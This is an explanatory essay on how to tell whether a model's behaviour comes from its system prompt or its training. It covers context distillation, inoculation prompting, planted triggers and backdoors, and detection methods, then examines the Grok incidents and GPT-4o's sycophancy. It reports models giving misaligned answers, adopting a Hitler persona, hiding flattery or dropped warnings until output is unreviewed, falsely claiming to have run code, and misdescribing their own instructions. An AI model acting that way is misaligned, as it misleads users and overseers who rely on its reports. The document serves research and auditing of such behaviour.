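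A newer version comes from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. A student model answers a question without the prompt. A teacher, which can be a frozen copy of the same model, reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. If *w* is the student's weights and *w*₀ the teacher's, training minimizes the average over the answer's tokens of

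*D*[*P*(*y*ₜ | *u*, earlier tokens; *w*) ‖ *P*(*y*ₜ | *s*, *u*, earlier tokens; *w*₀)]

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Only the teacher's input includes the system prompt *s*.

In one experiment, the prompt helped models recognize harmful online content. The table gives their accuracy on about 500 test items.

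| Model | No prompt | With prompt | After distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |

All three students did better than the teacher, which was the same model with the prompt. The prompt's content alone can't explain the difference, since the teacher had it too. The students also trained on many questions of the same kind, which probably helped.

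Suppose Fennick distilled its three sentences into its own copy of the model and stopped sending them. The assistant would still put Fennick pans first, but prompt extraction would find no instruction, and a deletion test would have no line to delete. The preference would now be a trained disposition, even though it began as a prompt.

An investigator who found the old prompt might restore it to see whether it still affects the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Context Returns*, using 14 combinations of distilled model and task. In eight of them, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and made many previously correct answers wrong. In some others the prompt still helped, which suggests that the model had absorbed only part of it. The distilled models had been trained to match their teachers only on inputs without the prompt, so nothing kept their answers stable when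 it returned. A change in behavior after adding a text is therefore poor evidence that the text is new to the model.

### Tying a behavior to a prompt

Training with a fixed prompt can make a behavior depend on that prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capital letters when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant.", the training answers were in normal English. The model learned both associations. Without "You are Bob.", the model would stop answering in Spanish, so the behavior would look prompt-driven in a deletion test, although the prompt doesn't mention Spanish.

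Such a link can also form by accident. Earlier research had found that training a model only on code with security holes also makes it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed such code with ordinary chat answers, and the effect seemed to disappear. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code.

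The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python template, while still asking about everyday matters such as how to make a quick buck. Although only 20% of the training data was insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were now misaligned. Deleting the template would bring the rate back to almost zero, yet the template contains nothing about harm. Someone who saw only the prompt and the effect of deleting it might blame the template, when the problem was what the model had learned to do in coding contexts.

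### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

Inoculation prompting uses this dependence deliberately. When training data teaches a model something useful along with something unwanted, the developer adds a prompt to the data requesting the unwanted behavior. After training, the developer removes the prompt, and the unwanted behavior mostly does not appear.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on math answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The resulting model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In a second run, they added the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only. Without that prompt, the new model reliably answered in French. Their explanation is that the prompt already makes Spanish likely, so training on those examples changes the model's general behavior less.

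A second paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* supports this explanation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behavior before training, and how well it suppressed the behavior when used in training. The two measures had correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth gave no correlation because a base model didn't follow any of the prompts. Small changes of wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

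A deletion test on an inoculated model is easy to misread. The model responds in Spanish with the prompt and stops when the prompt is removed, just as an ordinary model following the instruction would. The two behave differently only under other prompts that don't ask for Spanish.

Dubiński and colleagues tried such prompts on GPT-4.1. Their training data had 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that requested the same unusual answer format, with answers that fit the biography of Adolf Hitler. When test questions used that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten copies under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Tested without a system prompt, four copies never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. The researchers set aside one copy in which inoculation had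 failed. Under the training prompt, the other nine claimed the name nearly every time.

Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies of the model never claimed the persona's name, while others claimed it in up to 90% of answers. A different inoculation prompt worked better, with the persona returning only under very similar prompts. The range of prompts that trigger the persona therefore depends on the inoculation prompt and on chance differences between training runs.

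In a related experiment, the researchers inoculated GPT-4.1 against the effects of insecure code. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then produced misaligned answers, though they had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code. Misaligned answers were especially common under a prompt containing a phrase about offending "people who are politically correct", which also appears in the text xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. The experiment shows that the same prompt can be harmless with one version of a model and produce misaligned answers with another. It isn't evidence about how xAI trained Grok, because the model tested was GPT-4.1.

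*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the internal activity that different prompts cause in a model. Prompts whose activity is closer to that of the inoculation prompt bring back more of the suppressed behavior. This similarity is a better predictor than similar wording of how strongly a prompt will act as a trigger. Outsiders can use the method only on models whose internal activity they can read.

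Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has started using inoculation in Claude's production training, and that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in the company's tests. Whether the technique leaves triggers in Claude is unknown. The researchers' experiments used small-scale training on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers to a different task, 11.6% of its responses to the exact inoculation prompt were still misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. The harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect.

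### Building in a trigger

A trained trigger is a feature of the input that training has linked to a behavior. Researchers build triggers to study them. For example, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code, where the request contained a special sequence of characters, and 6,000 samples of secure code, where it didn't. The model then gave misaligned answers only when the sequence was present.

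A high rate of the behavior with the trigger isn't enough to confirm that the trigger works, because the model may have learned to do the same thing everywhere. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a guide to building models with deliberate flaws, therefore recommends two measurements:

*r* = rate of the behavior on inputs with the trigger

*r*c = rate of the behavior on matching inputs without it

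Only a high *r* with a low *r*c indicates a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-4o after training it on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time, and 0% of the time when "road trip" replaced "fishing trip". The trigger was in the user's message, so an investigator who deleted lines only from the system prompt would not have found it.

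### Trying to tell the difference from the answers alone

If distillation worked perfectly, the divergence *D* would be 0, and the distilled model's answers would have the same distribution as the prompted model's. No test could then tell the two apart without changing the input. Real training is imperfect and may leave differences, but recent studies have mostly identified which prompt or behavior is involved, not whether it is in the prompt or the weights.

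The study in which a base model detected a secret wish to harm the user illustrates this. Amram gave the base model a short description of a possible assistant, *h*, followed by a question and the answer under investigation. The base model then computed how likely that answer was. For two descriptions A and B, the evidence from several answers adds up:

Λ = Σᵢ [log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *h*A, *u*ᵢ) − log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *h*B, *u*ᵢ)]

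A high Λ favors A. Given 30 answers and six possible prompts, Olmo's base model picked the right prompt 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Asking chat models directly which prompt had produced the answers worked no better than guessing. But the method needs specific candidates. When the description mentioned only "a hidden intention", the method also flagged answers from a model whose prompt openly told it to love owls, so it was mostly detecting the presence of a prompt.

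Amram tested Olmo 3 7B and Qwen2.5-7B with the intention in the system prompt. He then trained new copies of Olmo on the prompted answers and questioned them without a system prompt. The base model still separated copies trained on "secret harm" answers from copies trained on "secret friend" answers, with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The method is therefore useful for detecting an intention, but a positive result doesn't show whether the intention is in the prompt or the weights.

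Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested whether a product's answers can reveal that it runs a paraphrased copy of a known prompt. They collected 288,000 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, and checked whether the suspect product's answers were closer in meaning to the original's than answers given under an unrelated prompt were. The detection score was 0.876 when both products used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. Adding one sentence asking for a formal tone could lower the score on short answers from 0.978 to 0.547. All the behavior studied came from prompts, so the paper doesn't test whether a trained imitation would look different.

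*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared prompting and training directly and found an obvious difference. When a prompt told Qwen-2.5 to act paranoid, it added disclaimers and advice to seek help. Versions trained on paranoid answers gave paranoid interpretations without any disclaimer. This is weak evidence about other cases, because a better prompt might remove the disclaimers and different training data might add them.

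A trained behavior is hardest to handle when its trigger is absent. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that answers would go to the user without review. One version flattered users, for example, and another left out safety warnings. Each had a control version without the flaw. The researchers tried ten methods of eliciting the behavior, such as supplying the first words of the model's answer, and collected 100 answers per model for each method. The flawed models and the controls produced the behavior at indistinguishable rates.

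Further training did separate the flawed models from the controls. The researchers trained each model on open examples of the behavior while letting only some of its weights change, typically 3 to 10%, and the flawed models learned their own hidden behavior faster than the controls. The method also worked on a habit nobody had planted, the tendency of Qwen3.6-35B to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. With 5% of the trainable weights allowed to change, the model reached 64% of the level of false claims that full training produced, compared with 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. The method reveals a tendency without knowledge of its trigger, but it requires permission to train the model, which a user of a chat app doesn't have.

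### Combining two tests

A model's answers alone rarely show whether a behavior comes from the prompt or from training, so the table combines the results of two tests: whether the behavior appears without the prompt, and whether other models show it when given the same prompt.

| | Other models show it with the prompt | Other models don't show it with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Appears without the prompt** | A common habit, or a trained habit that the prompt also encourages | A trained disposition particular to this model |
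| **Appears only with the prompt** | Prompt-driven behavior | Conditional behavior |

For the top-left case, the next step is to run the other models without the prompt. If they still show the behavior, either it is common among models or the questions elicit it. If they stop, the prompt contains instructions for something the first model does anyway, which is what distilling that prompt would produce. An earlier checkpoint can show when the behavior appeared, but confirming that the developer distilled this particular prompt would require training records.

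In the **top right** case, the main alternative explanation is that the chat template or the API provider adds an instruction for this model only. If the model is open, printing the full input shows whether this happened. With a closed model, the best available check is to repeat the test under several unrelated prompts and through another provider, if there is one.

**Bottom left.** The simplest explanation is that the model is obeying an explicit request. But an inoculated model also belongs here, since any model told to speak Spanish will probably do so. All the models should therefore receive related and opposite prompts that don't request the behavior. If only one model still shows it, training has linked the behavior to something in those prompts.

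**Bottom right.** This was the result in the invented brandy example. The model may have learned a link between the text and the behavior, or it may simply be better than the others at following that text. The most informative comparison is with the same model before the training. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) made this comparison with models trained to associate two behaviors. Prompts that requested only the first behavior also produced the second in 45 to 56% of answers, compared with 0% for the model without that training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found misalignment rates of 2% or less under each of four prompts before training on risky advice. After the training, the three prompts that resembled the training prompt raised the rate.

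Results won't always fit in one cell. In the Hitler experiment, inoculated models gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The rate for models without inoculation was 11%. The behavior was partly unconditional and partly conditional on the prompt, so calling it simply present or absent would be misleading.

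### Whether the behavior is the model's own

Some would say that a behavior belongs to a model only if the model shows it without special prompting. A capable model can play a villain, a salesman or a saint on request. If everything a prompt can bring out counted as the model's own behavior, nearly every behavior would belong to every capable model, and the label would be useless for comparing them. The person who wrote the prompt also chose the behavior and can end it by deleting a line.

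The Persona Selection Model, a theory that Amram tests, offers some support for this view. It holds that a base model learns to imitate many characters and that post-training selects one of them as the assistant. A villain brought out by a prompt would then be a different character from the assistant, produced by the same weights. But the theory makes "the model" ambiguous, since it could mean the usual assistant or the weights that can produce all the characters.

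A conditional behavior is arguably the model's own, because the prompt often doesn't contain it. Whoever wrote "Never adopt any unexpected characters" did not choose a Hitler persona, and the sentence forbids something close to it. The persona came from the training data. Deleting the sentence from one product would also leave the weights unchanged, so another company could trigger the same behavior with a different harmless line.

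The first argument is stronger when the prompt spells out the behavior and most models comply. The second is stronger when the prompt neither states nor implies the behavior and the same model without the training doesn't react to the prompt. Some cases fall in between, such as an assistant's extra caution with a 15-year-old, which came from both the developer's training and the operator's prompt.

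## Judging claims that a prompt edit caused an incident

xAI's Grok caused three public scandals on X in the first seven months of 2025, and each time the company blamed text in the prompt. The explanation is plausible, because a prompt edit can change an assistant's behavior within minutes, but it came from the company whose product had failed. Five tests help outsiders judge such a claim:

1. **Timing.** Did the behavior begin when the edit went live and end when the developer removed it? Anything that happened before the edit needs another cause. Behavior that continues afterwards may also have another cause, or the assistant may be finding traces of the incident on the web.
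2. **Text.** Has the developer published the exact wording? Without it, nobody else can run the next two tests.
3. **Replay.** Does the same model show the behavior again with the text restored, and stop with the text removed? A replay also needs the right surroundings, which for a bot on X include the posts above the question.
4. **Other models.** Do other models behave normally under the same text? If so, there is an interaction between the prompt and the weights, and the edit is only part of the explanation.
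5. **Other changes.** Did the developer change the model, its search tools or the material it retrieves at about the same time?

### The edits of February and May

In February, X users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee". In a post that Willison preserved, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

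Grok did exactly what the known wording instructed, so the edit convincingly explains the original behavior. It doesn't explain why Grok's answers about the two men stayed softer after xAI had removed the instruction, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. In April, Grok still didn't repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment of the output, and asked for more openness about such controls. Babuschkin replied "Good point", but didn't confirm either explanation. A routine model update or different search results could also have softened the answers.

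The second incident began on 14 May. When users asked Grok about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, CNBC got similar replies. xAI later said that someone had bypassed its review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day and edited the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic.

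Before xAI commented, two researchers had reached a similar conclusion from Grok's answers alone. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta argued that a change to the weights would have taken longer and affected only relevant questions. Grok was answering the baseball question and then talking about South Africa, as if someone had put the same text in front of every message. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but named two alternatives, badly executed further training and the kind of intervention Anthropic had used to make a version of Claude constantly mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The second is hard to exclude because it also makes a model raise one subject regardless of the question.

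The timing supports xAI's account, since the replies stopped within hours, but nobody outside the company could reproduce the edit. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the prompts xAI then published were mostly technical and showed no trace of political influence. A screenshot of the supposed wording circulated, but the wording came from Grok, which gave conflicting answers about its instructions. Its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, but its answer to other users was that it had instructions to treat the claim as real.

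On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this might be a side effect of the same edit. If xAI had removed the edit by the time the South Africa replies stopped, that explanation doesn't fit the timing. The ordinary prompt was another possible cause, since techyes shows that it described Grok as "extremely skeptical". By 21 May, Grok was citing mainstream academic sources on both subjects. If the skeptical line was still in the prompt then, it wasn't enough to cause the problem alone.

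### Two explanations for the July posts

The antisemitic posts of July are harder to explain because xAI changed the prompt more than once. The times below are Pacific.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 5–6 July | xAI's published prompt gains lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims; Grok repeats antisemitic ideas about Hollywood |
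| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | By xAI's later account, a code update adds old instructions to the @grok bot |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler"; xAI disables the bot's replies at about 3:13 p.m. |
| 8 or 9 July | xAI deletes the published line about politically incorrect claims (sources differ, perhaps because of time zones) |
| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI publishes its explanation |
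| By 15 July | A line allowing politically incorrect claims returns to the published prompt |

Observers first blamed the published changes to Grok's system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) attributed Grok's posts to that weekend's update, and so did Willison's "best guess" on 10 July.

xAI then blamed different text. Its statement, which a private page called *Groks instructies* reproduces at length, describes a set of "deprecated" instructions that a code change had added to the bot's input for 16 hours. xAI tested them by removing parts and identified three lines as the cause. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok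 go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

The timing fits the worst posts, since 11 p.m. to 3:13 p.m. is about 16 hours, but it doesn't fit everything. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes a reply from the preceding weekend in which Grok agreed that a particular group ran Hollywood and named Jewish executives. NBC News had found an older answer in which Grok criticized "antisemitic myths" on the same subject. On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were already complaining of a shift to the right. An edit made late on 7 July can't have caused the weekend's replies. The published edit might have caused them, but a few answers are weak evidence when the bot's answers vary so much.

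xAI removed both texts at nearly the same time, so the end of the incident doesn't help to separate the two explanations. A similar line was back in the published prompt by 15 July, apparently without bringing back the praise of Hitler, which suggests that the published line was not enough on its own to cause it. But xAI had made other changes to the bot by then, and those could also explain why the praise didn't return.

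The text supports xAI's account in one respect. The line about being "extremely skeptical" also appears among the deprecated instructions, so at least some of them were old. But the decisive line about offending people had never been in the public repository, and the statement words it inconsistently, as "You tell like it is" in the full list and "You tell it like it is" among the three lines blamed.

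Some evidence also suggests that Grok copies the tone around it. In one conversation from *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's conversations on X, a user asks why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water and then insults Grok with a slur. Grok replies in similarly coarse language but gives a factual explanation about heat and muscle proteins. Copying someone's tone is a smaller step than adopting their views, so this example supports only part of xAI's explanation. xAI evidently considered copying a problem. Neumann and colleagues record that on 12 July it added "You never parrot the crap from context" to the published prompt.

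xAI's account is weakest on whether other changes contributed. *No, Grok, No*, a post by the blogger thezvi, collects doubts raised in the days before xAI gave its explanation. One observer pointed out that a larger edit two days earlier had removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results, and that Musk's own posts suggested further training. Another thought Grok's choice of sources could explain its partisan answers. The Grok account's first response to the scandal mentioned places "where training could be improved", but xAI later called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

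*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) also refers to a post in which Musk invited users to supply "divisive facts" for Grok's training. The post shows that he intended to influence the model's weights, but not that such material had reached the model behind the July posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers all probably contributed.

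Grok behaved normally in private chats, according to both thezvi and xAI. This is the best evidence that a change in the weights alone didn't cause the incident. Outsiders don't know whether the private and public versions used the same weights, but if they did, the difference must have come from the prompt, the surrounding posts or another part of the product.

### Attempts to replay the prompts

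xAI did run replays. It removed lines to see which ones mattered, and after deleting the whole set it simulated the threads that had set off the posts. It reported no rates, sample answers or model version, so the result rests on its word.

The New York Times made the closest outside attempt. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, using system prompts that xAI had used at different times. When they asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt.

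By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The Decoder describes this third as still leaning left, but FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as saying that they had moved left. A version of Grok for businesses, without the editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers.

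If the same API model answered under every prompt, the reporters' test is good evidence that xAI's edits changed Grok's political slant. But it didn't recreate either scandal, because the reporters didn't have the prompt text from 14 May and didn't test the instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts. They also asked their questions directly, without a thread of extremist posts above them.

A fuller test would use the published prompt from early July, with and without the deprecated instructions, and pair each version with a neutral thread and a hostile one. Running all four combinations on the July version of Grok and on several other models would show how much the instructions, the thread and the weights each contributed. The other models are easy to obtain, but outsiders depend on xAI for the July version of Grok.

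### Whether a prompt edit could be enough

Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt update. He argued that a small prompt change can't push other models into racism, Nazism and rape fantasies. thezvi was similarly confident that the published line would have had no such effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

The best reply is that an edit can cause an incident without fully explaining the behavior. If Grok wouldn't have praised Hitler on 8 July without the added lines, they caused the incident in the ordinary sense, even if the same lines wouldn't have affected Claude. Grok was susceptible because of its weights, and the edit explains why the incident happened that night. Bicking himself allowed for this, writing that even if the edit unlocked the behavior, its ability to do so would point to a "much looser approach to model safety" at xAI.

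Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.1 shows that a prompt's effect can depend on how the model was trained. A prompt with a similar phrase about offending people produced misaligned answers only in copies of the model with a particular training history. xAI's tests are compatible with this pattern, because they removed lines from one model's prompt but didn't try the same prompt on different models.

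Bicking's claim about other models also needs testing. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the deprecated instructions on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini with hostile posts in the context. Hadas Gold of CNN tried a related experiment, asking paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok for antisemitic remarks. According to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*, Grok complied after some trying. Gold made her requests as a user, so Grok could produce such remarks without a special edit to its system prompt. This supports Bicking's suspicion about Grok's training, but it doesn't explain why the posts suddenly appeared in July.

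### Grok 4's searches

Grok 4 had two problems that xAI didn't blame on a prompt edit. One was that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* describes a case in which a user asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok wrote in its visible reasoning that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", searched for his posts and answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

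By xAI's account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. A model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acts, but the searches were visible. The other problem arose when Grok was asked its surname, which led it to the "MechaHitler" meme from the week before. The first incident had ended, but a newer model was giving similar answers because of the traces it had left on the web. Someone relying on timing alone might have concluded that the deprecated instructions were still active.

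xAI dealt with both problems by adding the prompt lines that told Grok to rely on its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about itself. It later extended the instruction not to search in such cases with the words "even when asked". The prompt that Kröger and Barkett reproduce also tells Grok to reject any vulgar earlier replies of its own that turn up in search results. All of this was a remedy for the model's reasoning and its search results. No earlier edit had to be undone.

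### GPT-4o's sycophancy

A prompt fix can mislead observers, as it did with GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April, and ChatGPT began to praise almost anything users wrote. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI then announced a first fix, saying the company had "launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

Observers looked for a line in the system prompt that might have caused the problem. Pliny the Liberator, a hacker, had extracted the prompt from before and after the fix, and Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old version instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Fortune (2025) reported that Pliny's comparison had identified changes that could have caused the problem.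 On 30 April, Willison wrote that, "in the absence of a denial", he had decided to believe the fix involved removing the line about the user's vibe.

He later added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The phrase failed the timing test because it was there before the flattery began.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the sycophancy to training. The update had made several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm quickly, and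 on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

These invented rates show why such a fix says little about the cause:

| Weights | Prompt | Replies with excessive praise |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 5% |
| New | Old | 40% |
| New | Fixed | 15% |

In the notation used earlier, where *B*(*w*, *p*) is the rate of a behavior with weights *w* and prompt *p*, the two comparisons are

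cause = *B*(new, old prompt) − *B*(old, old prompt) = 35 points

fix = *B*(new, fixed prompt) − *B*(new, old prompt) = −25 points

The prompt fix reduces the praise considerably, even though the whole increase came from the weights. Models learn to follow instructions, so a prompt can restrain a trained habit it didn't cause. A fix that deletes a line is better evidence that the prompt was the cause than a fix that adds one, but the deleted line may have been harmless until the weights changed. McLaughlin's remark and OpenAI's later account could both be true if the new model reacted more strongly to a prompt that had caused no problems with the old one. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that would show whether this happened.

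ChatGPT's instruction to match the user's vibe resembles Grok's instruction to reflect the tone of a post, yet ChatGPT did not become known for praising Hitler. This slightly supports Bicking's view. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT was mostly answering people in private rather than joining public threads where others were trying to provoke it.

### What a developer gains from each explanation

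A company that blames the prompt can promise a quick repair and protect the model's reputation. This mattered to xAI in July because it had released Grok 4 the day after disabling the bot and was selling API access to it. But blaming the prompt also means admitting that somebody wrote the offending sentence. xAI reduced that embarrassment by blaming a former OpenAI employee in February, an unauthorized edit in May and obsolete code in July.

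Blaming training is worse for a company than blaming a prompt edit, because it casts doubt on every product that uses the same weights and may require the company to withdraw a model. But it also lets the company present the behavior as an accident. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the subject, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later post was more damaging, because in it OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off and that it had released the model anyway. Such an admission makes the rest of the account more credible, though it doesn't replace data.

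Blaming users is a third option. On 9 July 2025, before xAI named any faulty instructions, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. Months later, he blamed "adversarial prompting" after Grok ranked him above Isaac Newton and Jesus. When users had Grok make sexualized images of real people, including children, around the turn of 2026, he warned that those users would "suffer consequences", according to Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt. Users' requests contributed to these incidents, but xAI controls the weights, prompt and product filters that determine how Grok responds to them.

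In August 2026, Grok repeated false and violent statements about Musk that users had put in their X profiles and asked it to repeat. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no statement from xAI, only Grok's own claim of a "prompt-injection glitch". Grok's description of itself is weak evidence, but the users' requests and profile texts were enough to explain the words it posted without any secret edit. Later that month, Grok gave nonsensical replies, which The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch. Such a glitch could be in the prompt, the weights or the servers, so outsiders have nothing specific to test.
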